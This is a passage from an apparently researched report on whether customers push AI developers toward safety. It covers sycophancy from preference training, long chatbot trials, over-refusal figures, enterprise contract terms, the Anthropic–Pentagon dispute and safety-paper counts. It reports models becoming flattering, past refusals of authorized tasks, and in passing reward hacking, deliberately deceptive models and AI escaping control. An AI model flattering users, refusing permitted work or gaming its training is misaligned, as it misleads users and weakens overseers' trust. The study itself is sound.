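β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose the model flatters 20% of the time before training, and people prefer flattery only 55% of the time. After training, the model flatters 23% of the time with a strong penalty (β = 1) and 65% of the time with a weak one (β = 0.1). Users' preferences are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the developer's choice of β.

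Real training is messier, since developers have limited data and use other reward signals too. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect with real people. They trained a small open model on preferences that people around the world had expressed in 2023. Two years later, they invited 530 of those people, from 52 countries, to compare the trained versions with the original without knowing which was which.

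People rated the trained versions about four to six points higher on a 100-point scale. The trained versions were also more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and behaved more like a friend and less like a tool. But they also gave more specific answers, and specificity was the best predictor of a high rating. Multiplying each change by the strength of its link to ratings suggests that greater specificity was worth about 2.2 points and greater sycophancy about 1.1. These estimates are rough, because Kirk and colleagues didn't vary the traits separately and another AI model scored the traits.

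Users mostly wanted answers that dealt with their own situation, which is harmless and often useful, so a developer might be able to remove the flattery and keep much of what users like. But a single approval score does not distinguish flattery from attention to the user's situation.

Sycophancy can come from users' ratings, but also from the AI models that developers use to grade answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that training can make a model more agreeable when the grading instructions define supportiveness or courtesy as validating users or being reluctant to correct them. A company could therefore produce a flattering chatbot without collecting any customer ratings.

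### Emotional use over several weeks

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but a person may confide in a chatbot for months. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. They assigned some participants to discuss personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, and gave others no chatbot.

After three weeks, people with the agreeable chatbot were almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral chatbot, scoring 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Because the chatbots were randomly assigned, it's reasonable to attribute this difference to the chatbot. But the difference is small, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with others. The study was also too short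 to show whether anyone's friendships suffered.

Throughout the trial, participants found the agreeable chatbot more helpful and felt better after using it. A developer surveying them after each session would have seen nothing wrong.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that tried to build a relationship with the user and chatbots that avoided it. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood in the moment by about 2.5 percentage points. This benefit shrank over repeated sessions and wellbeing did not lastingly improve, but people remained attached to the chatbots. Someone may keep returning to a companion after it has stopped making them happier. This offers some support for OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which might then fall even while usage stays high.

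The month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), is harder to interpret. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers gave them different kinds of topics to discuss and measured outcomes including loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use.

The trial randomly assigned participants to types of conversation, so it can measure the effect of each type. But participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so the finding that the heaviest users fared worst is only a correlation. A related OpenAI survey of more than 4,000 users has the same weakness.

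To test the effect of heavy use directly, researchers could limit some people to ten minutes a day and let the rest use the chatbot as much as they like. Until someone does that, a developer can still treat the correlation as a warning sign and check on heavy users, since they may be more likely to be struggling, whether or not the chatbot caused their problems.

### How users react to refusals

Users' wishes and their safety are easier to reconcile in the case of refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States to play someone with harmless or malicious motives and judge prepared answers to questions. The way the chatbot refused affected their opinions more than anything else. They preferred partial compliance, in which the chatbot helps with the safe part of a request and holds back the rest.

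Suppose someone asks what happens if they mix two cleaning products. A partial answer would warn that the mixture gives off a toxic gas and tell them to open a window, without explaining how to produce more of the gas. This leaves the user happier and safer than a flat refusal, which doesn't protect someone who already has the products in hand.

Yet Zheng and colleagues found that leading models rarely answered this way and that the reward models used in training seldom favoured it, so developers were not simply giving users what they liked. OpenAI has since moved towards such answers. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) describes safety training that focuses on whether the model's answer is safe. This change came after the refusal experiment, but nothing suggests that the experiment or customers' complaints prompted it.

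The researchers showed participants one answer at a time and couldn't confirm that participants stayed in role. More importantly, the ratings don't account for harm to third parties. Someone trying to make a poison would also prefer a partial answer to a refusal, and might combine several partial answers into something dangerous. Users' ratings can help a developer decide how to refuse, but they are a poor guide to which requests to refuse.

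Over-refusal harms users, and it dominates their experience of safeguards because so few requests are dangerous. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million questions about infectious diseases, and ten of the questions come from people who intend harm. A filter that blocks nine of those ten and 1% of the others would refuse about 10,000 harmless requests, so more than 99.9% of the people it turns away would have done nothing wrong.

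If the developer went by complaints alone, it would loosen the filter. That might be a mistake, because stopping one of the nine could outweigh all the annoyance. But the annoyance isn't trivial, since some of the 10,000 are nurses or worried parents who need an answer. Partial compliance would reduce their loss without giving the nine everything they want.

### What people say they want

Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people describing their ideal chatbot mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. But Naveed and Fain's own participants gave lower ratings to the chatbot that was best at sticking to the truth.

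People can say they want the truth and still prefer flattering chatbots without being hypocrites. They may dislike how a chatbot delivers the truth, and they can't always tell which answer is true. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described flattering chatbots as "objective" or "honest", so those users may have believed they were getting what they had asked for.

Users also worry about privacy more than they act on it. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants and weighted the results to represent users nationally. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained its models on what they typed. People who did know took more steps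 to protect themselves, and knowledge predicted these steps better than concern did. This fits the economic argument that customers can't reward protection unless they can observe it.

The same survey suggests that trust doesn't determine which product people use. Among people who ranked both, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users, and Claude for 7%. The people who ranked both may not be typical of all users, and trusting a company isn't the same as thinking its model is safe. Still, if trust outweighed price, habit and familiarity, the gap in use would probably be smaller.

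### What they would pay for

Zou also put prices on some safeguards. Each participant made six choices between imaginary subscriptions that differed in price and in how the company handled conversations. From these choices, Zou estimated how much more people would pay each month for each protection:

- $11.20 to prevent people from reviewing their conversations
- $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers
- $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training

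These are privacy protections, and one of them, preventing human review, can conflict with product safety. For example, OpenAI's staff review flagged messages before the company alerts a teenager's parents. People in Zou's experiment would pay the most to prevent human review, and the amount rose to $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. Those tasks may include the conversations where a reviewer could help most. Users might accept review in emergencies, which Zou didn't ask about. But a developer that simply sold the most valued feature could make its product less safe for someone in crisis.

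The amounts are also hypothetical, since nobody had to pay. Zou, who works for the company Profound, describes them as relative values rather than market prices. They show that users dislike human review much more than training on their data, but a company might not be able to charge users $11 to avoid human review.

Other studies don't show how much people would pay for safety either. Participants in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues would have paid 33 to 43 cents more a week for the versions trained on people's preferences, which were also more sycophantic. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay for AI agents, so trust may bring in customers, but it didn't reliably predict how much they would pay. The typical amount was $8.99 a month for help at work and $2, the lowest amount, for help with mental health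 and emotional support, one of the areas where product safety matters most.

No good study appears to have measured how much users would pay for safety. Researchers could offer people real subscriptions that differ in how well the chatbot handles a crisis, how often it corrects their mistakes, and how thoroughly outsiders have tested whether it helps with weapons. The outside testing would mostly protect other people, so if users paid extra for it, that would be evidence against the economic prediction that they won't pay to protect third parties.

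## What business buyers ask for and what their contracts secure

Before a business buyer signs a contract, its lawyers and security staff can press the developer for better terms, which an ordinary user can't do. Surveys and contracts suggest that buyers mostly use this influence to protect their own data, budgets and operations. In the best-documented dispute over harm to third parties, the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to put fewer limits on its model.

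### What buyers say they want

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, surveyed 100 chief information officers, who run their companies' technology, and interviewed more than two dozen buyers. They found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability when buyers chose a model. One executive said that most models were now good enough for most tasks, so price mattered more. Companies usually still wanted a leading model for demanding or highly visible work, but they often chose on cost alone for simple internal tasks.

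Security is narrower than safety because keeping intruders and rivals away from a company's data does not stop a stranger from misusing the same model. An earlier a16z survey, *16 Changes to the Way Enterprises Are Building and Buying Generative AI*, found that buyers drawn to open-source models cared more about control than cost. To these buyers, control meant keeping their own data secure and understanding why a model gave a particular answer.

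Buyers have since become more willing to trust developers with their data. In the January 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, about 80% of executives at large companies were comfortable getting models directly from a developer instead of through a cloud provider, up from about 40% in March 2024. When an established software company offered a suitable product, 65% preferred it, citing trust, easier purchasing and a better fit with their existing systems. But Wang and colleagues attributed some developers' gains in customers to what their models could do, and didn't mention any developer's safety record.

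For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed a much broader group of 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of whom worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. One in five said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. McKinsey also asked which AI risks organisations were working to reduce, from inaccuracy and loss of privacy to unauthorized actions and threats to national security. The 92 respondents whose organisations profited most from AI were much more likely than the rest to report working to reduce the risk of unauthorized actions and of attacks that use AI to exploit technical weaknesses.

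A company can do much of that work without asking anything of a developer, for example by having employees check a model's answers. The McKinsey results therefore show which risks worry businesses, but not whether those worries affect whose model they buy. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits if executives believe that the most successful companies manage risk actively.

Investors run many of the other surveys, and the results can look suspiciously favorable to the companies they have invested in. Wang and colleagues, whose firm owns part of OpenAI, found that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 US decision-makers for Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. They estimated that Anthropic led with 40% of business spending, against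 27% for OpenAI. The two firms measured different markets, which may explain the gap. Menlo included start-ups that build products on top of the models, while the other survey left out coding-tool start-ups, which are some of Anthropic's best customers.

Yet both firms attributed Anthropic's growth largely to how well its models write software. Their agreement is more useful evidence than either market-share figure, because one of the firms had no financial reason to praise Anthropic. The evidence against safety as a selling point would be stronger if the firms had asked buyers to rank a developer's safety record alongside price and performance.

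Lay users influence some of these purchases too. Several technology chiefs said they had bought ChatGPT for their companies because employees already loved it. Tully and colleagues estimated that 27% of business spending on AI applications began with individual users, nearly four times the share for ordinary software. Buyers also use public rankings such as LM Arena to narrow their options. LM Arena ranks models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer, so visitors' taste for agreeable answers could affect what a business buys even if nobody there wants flattery.

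### What the standard terms protect

Developers write contract terms to win buyers' business, so the terms offer a check on what buyers say they want. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's published terms as of 2025, except where it gives another date. Large buyers can negotiate different terms.

| Protection | Business customers | Individual users |
|---|---|---|
| No training on conversations | The default | OpenAI users had to change a setting; Anthropic asked users to choose, with permission already switched on |
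| Limits on how long the developer keeps data | Administrators could set limits on some plans, and some API customers could arrange for no storage | Anthropic kept data for up to five years if the user allowed training, and for 30 days otherwise |
| Legal defence if someone claims an answer infringes copyright | Included, with conditions | Not included |
| Control over accounts | Administrators could manage staff accounts and permissions | Users managed their own settings |
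| An outside auditor's report on data security | Available to buyers | Not part of the plan |
| Notice before a model disappears | At least 60 days for models in Anthropic's API | ChatGPT users had 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's removal in 2026 |

Lay users could get some of these protections by finding the right setting, but they first had to know they needed it, and most people in Zou's survey didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations. Developers did not sell other protections to individuals. A freelance illustrator with an ordinary subscription, for example, could not buy the copyright defence that her corporate client received.

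In 2025, the judge in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted. The order covered ordinary subscribers but not ChatGPT Enterprise customers. For several months, if a manager deleted chats from both her work and personal accounts, OpenAI could erase the work chats but had to keep the personal ones.

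Almost everything in the table protects the buyer's data, legal position or daily operations, as economic theory predicts. The auditor's report, usually called a SOC 2 report, covers matters such as who can access a company's systems and how the company responds to a breach. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the model would help someone design a pathogen.

Some protections for buyers may make misuse harder to catch, because a developer can't search conversations it hasn't kept. Buyers seem to care about retention. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists data-retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons the company's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. His explanation is an informed guess, and he gives more weight to the quality of competing models.

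### The people who don't sign

A patient who relies on a hospital's chatbot hasn't signed the hospital's contract with the developer, but some of the contract's protections still cover her. If the developer promises not to train on the hospital's conversations, that promise includes her questions about her medicines. The developer's promise to defend the hospital against copyright claims doesn't help her, however. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, her claim depends on the law, not on what the developer promised the hospital.

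An administrator's controls can protect company secrets, but on some business plans they also let an employer obtain its employees' conversations. A nurse who asks the hospital's chatbot about her own depression may be better protected from the developer than she would be using a chatbot at home, but less protected from her employer.

Staff can also lose the company's protections without meaning to. Tully and colleagues noted that many employees pay for AI tools with their own credit cards. If a nurse pastes a patient's notes into her personal account, the terms for individual users apply instead of those the hospital negotiated, and neither the patient nor the hospital's purchasing department learns of it.

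### What the Pentagon demanded

Most large buyers negotiate in private. The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) is unusual because much of it took place in public and in court. It concerned limits on how the customer could use the model, which protected mostly third parties.

In July 2025, the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other US AI companies. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only leading AI model built into the military's classified systems, according to Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety*. The department wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

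Anthropic asked for two exceptions, one for fully autonomous weapons and one for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company said today's models were too unreliable for weapons that act without human control, and that using them this way would endanger both soldiers and civilians. It objected to mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, which better technology would not fix.

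Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to back down. He threatened to shut it out of military work and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over private industry. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was having the company declared a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

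The department was acting partly as a buyer and partly as a government. A private customer can cancel its own contract but can't tell thousands of other companies to cancel theirs, so an unhappy bank or hospital could probably do less harm to a developer than the dispute suggests.

### The case for each side

The government was reasonably concerned about depending on a supplier that might refuse its requests, because an officer who plans an operation around an AI system needs to know that it will do the job. In the later court ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security tasks that the department considered authorized under its contract (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The government could point to earlier refusals by Claude, although Anthropic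 had since resolved them.

There is also a democratic argument for the government's position. Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, and courts and Congress can restrain him, but they have no similar control over the head of an AI company. If every supplier could set its own conditions on lawful military activity, elected officials would have to negotiate defence policy with unelected executives.

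Just Security answered that "lawful" was too vague a limit. Its meaning depends on official interpretations, some of them secret, and a developer can't check how the military uses a model inside classified systems. Anthropic had also been open about its restrictions. A buyer that knows about a limit in advance can plan around it or choose another supplier, so a disclosed limit is very different from a hidden flaw planted by an enemy.

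Anthropic and the Pentagon describe the limits on Claude's use differently. On CNBC in November, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic says it asked for. If Michael is right, many defence contractors would have found Claude of little use in their main business, whereas Anthropic's account, if complete, means the company refused only a small part of what the military might want to do.

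### What the courts decided

The department had used two laws to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so Anthropic sued twice. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked one of the labels and Trump's order to federal agencies. In August she struck down that label and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights by punishing the company for criticizing it. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she also found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products.

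Anthropic lost the second case on September 25, when a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the law applied to what the company did, regardless of why. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government's version of Claude once it was in use, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

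Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. A rule that punishes openly stated limits gives developers a reason to have fewer limits or to say less about them.

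In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would let the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to hear the case. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, and its contractors can use Claude for other customers but not in their Pentagon work.

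### How rival developers responded

Just Security had urged OpenAI, Google and xAI to take the same position as Anthropic. Because so few companies make leading models, the military would have struggled to replace all of them at once. But before Anthropic's deadline passed, xAI signed an agreement that reportedly let the military use its Grok model in classified settings without restrictions. OpenAI also made a deal with the Pentagon. By May 1, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems.

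Replacing Claude took time. The military used it to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, Freedom Bunker reports, citing CNBC. By mid-June, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models and would no longer depend on a single provider, according to Fortune (2026).

The department therefore failed to change Anthropic's terms but found other suppliers within months. One developer's limits do little to protect third parties when the buyer can easily go elsewhere. Someone worried about mass surveillance, for example, gains little from Anthropic's refusal if the government can use Grok instead. The refusal may still have slowed the government down and drawn public attention to the issue.

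### Whether other customers moved

Some members of the public took Anthropic's side. On February 28, the day after the deadline, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store. Harris and Cho also mention reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT to protest OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon.

This is some of the best evidence that lay users will reward a developer for protecting people other than themselves, although many of them may have feared being surveilled. But downloading a free app takes little effort, and Anthropic was widely covered in the news that weekend, so some people must have tried Claude out of curiosity. To show that users switched developers, researchers would need to know how many of the new users were still using Claude months later, how many paid, and how many had stopped using ChatGPT.

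Some defence contractors stopped using Claude after Hegseth's announcement, while others waited to see what would happen. Anthropic says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic was suing over the damage, so it had reason to make the figure look large.

Even so, most of Anthropic's market grew quickly. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 the year before, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). Other parts of the government kept buying. According to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026), Anthropic agreed in October to give federal, state and local bodies a 40%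 discount, and it says about 500 of them already use Claude.

Anthropic's growth shows that refusing one very large customer didn't ruin it. But demand for AI was rising so sharply that the company could have lost billions and still grown this fast. Many other businesses would have wanted Claude's coding tools anyway, so the growth isn't evidence that they bought Claude because of the refusal.

Customer demand doesn't explain the refusal very well either, and the company's convictions are the simplest explanation. The biggest customer in the dispute wanted the limits gone, and the surge in downloads came afterwards. Anthropic might have hoped that a public stand would please other customers or its own staff, but that would have been risky. Even the full $200 million contract was only about 1.4% of the $14 billion a year that Anthropic was earning at its February pace, but Hegseth was threatening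 an order to every military contractor that could have affected a much larger share.

### Safety, performance and price

The investment site inter.capital argues that Anthropic's legal structure and published safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare, where buyers look at governance before they sign contracts. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes defence a poor example. The claim is more plausible for hospitals and banks, which must satisfy their own regulators.

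Businesses seem to choose Claude more for performance than for safety. In the January 2026 survey, Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, where buyers said its models had improved quickly, while OpenAI led in customer support and general chatbots. If businesses chose Claude mainly because they considered it safe, it should do especially well in jobs such as customer support, where a bad answer reaches the public. OpenAI's lead may be partly due to entering the market first. Still, 75% of Anthropic's customers in the survey were using one of its two newest top models, so they seem to have been paying for ability even when cheaper, longer-tested versions were available.

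Price matters most when several models can do the job. A company that only needs to summarize meeting notes can buy the cheapest acceptable model, and a developer with expensive safety tests may lose that sale. Switching is harder once a company has built a complicated agent around one model, because its engineers would have to rewrite and retest the instructions. The company might then stay with a developer whose safety record had worsened, just as it would accept a price rise.

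Safety may matter more for keeping customers than for winning them. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warns that as AI agents get more access to real systems, a failure could damage businesses' trust in Anthropic. Anthropic gives investors a similar warning in its prospectus, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Similarly, many passengers would avoid an airline that had just crashed, though few pay extra for the one with the best safety record.

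Better data could separate these explanations. Developers know which deals they lost and often ask why, but rarely publish the answers. The questionnaires that banks and hospitals send to suppliers would show whether these buyers ask about tests for dangerous abilities or only about data security. Researchers could also adapt Zou's pricing experiment for executives, with an independent safety grade as one of the product's features. If half the executives chose the better grade when it cost 4% more and everything else was equal, the better grade would be worth about 4% of the price to a typical buyer.

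Sales figures alone can't settle the question, because too much happened at once. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its pause pledge and also refused the Pentagon, so a buyer who cared about safety could have found reason either to leave Anthropic or to join it.

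## What developers' published research covers

A developer's research papers also reflect its priorities, because each takes staff time and computing power that could have gone to something else. If customers direct safety research, developers should publish a lot about faults customers notice, such as invented facts, and little about harms customers enjoy or never see. Counts of papers partly fit this prediction, but they fit other explanations about as well.

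### How Strauss and colleagues counted papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares research on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). The team collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly through OpenAlex, a public database of research. OpenAlex had nothing from Anthropic and little from OpenAI, so the team added papers and research posts from those companies' websites.

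A keyword search then picked out about half of the papers, those with words such as "risk", "privacy" or "evaluation" in the title or abstract. An OpenAI language model checked these and rejected most, leaving 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The model also put each paper into one of eight categories, such as ethics and bias, or alignment (making a model behave as people intend).

Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. Counted this way, the companies published 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. About one in six of the companies' papers dealt with safety and reliability, compared with one in eight of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

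### How few papers covered high-risk uses

The team also searched all the papers, including those not about safety, for words related to eight high-risk areas. Only 4% of company papers (67) and 6% of university papers (217) matched.

The 4% is easy to misread because most of the papers behind it are not about safety. In *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary from their research group, the AI Disclosures Project, the researchers wrote that 96% of companies' "safety" outputs stopped at concerns that arise before release. Their paper doesn't support that. It lists the share of papers in each area that were about safety, and these shares imply that roughly one in six safety papers, from companies and universities together, mentioned a high-risk area.

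The companies wrote 30% of the papers in the sample. The last column of the table shows how many papers they would have written in each area if their share there were also 30%.

| Area | Companies | Universities | Companies at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 19 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 13 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 18 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 7 |
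| Effects on users' behaviour | 6 | 16 | 7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 6 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 |

### Whether customers explain the pattern

Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives explain much of the neglect. A company that studies how its product affects people may find evidence that plaintiffs can use against it or that puts off buyers. The AI Disclosures Project adds that companies mostly do research that makes their products more usable.

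The universities don't sell chatbots, yet they neglected the same areas almost as much, which weakens this explanation. The gap between the companies' 4% share and the universities' 6% comes from two areas, medicine and misinformation. If companies had written about those two as often as universities did, they would have published about 28 more papers, and their share would also have been about 6%. Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington have medical schools, which may account for part of the difference in medicine.

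Universities might neglect these areas partly because they follow companies, whose papers average 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. But universities don't simply copy the companies' priorities, since they kept publishing on ethics and bias when companies had largely stopped.

The figures for accuracy fit the customer explanation better. Universities published about 2.3 papers for every company paper overall (Strauss and colleagues round this to 2.5), but the two groups were nearly level on invented facts and coding errors, which paying customers soon notice. Companies published less than half as many papers on misinformation as expected from their overall share. This also fits, because misinformation can satisfy the customer while harming third parties, as when a political campaign uses a chatbot to write fake news stories that deceive voters.

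Companies published less on medicine and finance than the 30% share predicts. Hospitals and banks pay for AI products and have to answer for mistakes, so companies that followed their customers should have published more than predicted in these areas.

Research on behavioural effects should be the clearest test of customers' influence, because it includes work on flattery. Companies published 6 papers in this area and universities published 16. That is almost exactly the companies' usual share, though it looks low next to the figures for accuracy. Neither group paid much attention to the subject, and companies neglected it no more than universities did.

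The counts are also too small to show much about motives. If each of the 22 behavioural papers had a 30% chance of coming from a company, companies would usually account for between 3 and 11 of them. Even if companies were equally inclined to study accuracy and behaviour, chance would produce a contrast as large as the one in the table more than one time in ten. Chance is a less likely explanation for the high count for accuracy and the low count for misinformation, but both could have causes other than customers. Researchers can test accuracy in an afternoon with a list of questions and known answers, whereas a study of dependence needs volunteers for weeks. Developers also want accurate models because accuracy is part of what makes a model capable.

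The keywords also make the comparison less clear. The behavioural search included "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. This is a fault in the model and need not affect users' behaviour. The search didn't include "loneliness" or "emotional dependence", so it could have missed the month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT, which measured both.

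Counting papers also gives an obscure paper the same weight as a famous one, such as Anthropic's 2023 study of sycophancy, which has shaped how other researchers think about the problem. The companies' 6 behavioural papers had 581 citations in total, while the universities' 16 had 198.

### What the count leaves out

Google published 969 of the 1,527 company papers in this sample (63%), while OpenAI and Anthropic together published 126 (8%). The averages are therefore weak evidence about OpenAI, whose ChatGPT users are the lay customers we know most about. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that their sample also misses an OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback that had about 13,000 citations.

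The study excluded system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests and safeguards at release. A developer's test for flattery would not count as research if the result appeared only in a system card.

Counting papers also misses work that developers never publish. According to the AI Disclosures Project, OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it was already researching emotional reliance but had not made that research part of its release process. Someone counting papers could conclude that OpenAI had ignored the subject, when the more serious failure was that it had studied the subject without letting the results affect its launches.

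Commercial pressure can also lead developers to publish less without doing less research. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that the company was holding research back to stay ahead of rivals. If developers keep their best techniques secret for this reason, published papers may underrepresent the work that customers value most. They may also underrepresent research into harms, which lawyers would rather keep private. Outsiders don't know which kind of research the companies hold back more.

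The data end in March 2025, a month before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, so they can't show whether companies changed their research afterwards.

### Concern about catastrophic risk

Strauss and colleagues' second explanation for the neglect is what they call "x-risk" (existential risk) ideology. They argue that research on alignment and testing grew out of a fear that advanced AI could escape human control. Someone with this fear sees the model itself as the danger and studies it in the laboratory, whereas a psychologist might study the people who use it. In the abstract of the journal version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), they write that companies' attention to problems in use has waned as commercial demands and existential risk took precedence.

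"Ideology" is a loaded word for this. If the danger is real, most people would want developers to study it, and some neglect of smaller harms may be a reasonable tradeoff. But the explanation matters here whether or not the fear is justified, because it would mean that researchers set much of the agenda based on their own convictions rather than customers' priorities.

To separate the two explanations, we can look at research that might prevent a catastrophe but does little for customers. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on how to develop AI that is unlikely to lead to large-scale accidents or misuse, all published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into eleven approaches and judged whether research on each would improve a company's reputation, help it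 comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. The table gives their judgements about product usefulness for seven of the approaches.

| Approach | Papers | Would it make products more useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Yes, much more helpful |
| Interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) | 19 | Indirectly |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | Yes, for high-stakes work |
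| Tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | Perhaps slightly |
| Honesty | 3 | Yes, significantly |
| Preventing models from seeking power | 3 | No, it could limit them |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 | Yes, as AI agents spread |

The largest category is also the most useful to customers, as the commercial explanation predicts. But researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, and it later turned out to make chatbots much more pleasant to use. Either concern about catastrophe or concern about sales could therefore explain those 31 papers.

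Interpretability is a better test because Delaney and colleagues thought most customers would barely notice progress in it, yet it had the second-most papers. Anthropic wrote most of them, which Delaney and colleagues suggest may be due to the company's own values and history. They also expected more honest models to open up new markets, but only three papers were on honesty. Usefulness to customers is therefore a poor guide to what the companies published, though a paper on honesty may have been counted in another category, since each paper could be in only one.

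Delaney and colleagues also point out that impressive interpretability research helps a company hire. Papers in general are an imperfect measure of customers' influence, because hardly any lay users read them, while regulators and the engineers a developer hopes to recruit do. A developer could therefore follow its customers closely when deciding what to build even if they had no influence on what it published.

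Some safety research can create legal risk. To study deception, for example, researchers may train a small model to deceive. Companies had published only one paper of this kind. Delaney and colleagues thought companies might hold back because the results could encourage regulation, or help a court find that the company had known about a danger. They predicted that such work would progress slowly unless governments, universities or charities paid for it.

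The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its coverage ends in July 2024. It also doesn't show how much the companies' values mattered, because Delaney and colleagues deliberately left them out of the analysis. They noted that all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks, but they couldn't tell how such values would affect the choice between research topics.

### Research published since March 2025

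*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) includes system cards and data up to the end of 2025, which fills two of the gaps in the count by Strauss and colleagues. It looks for two harms: addiction to chatbots and deskilling, in which people lose abilities they no longer practise.

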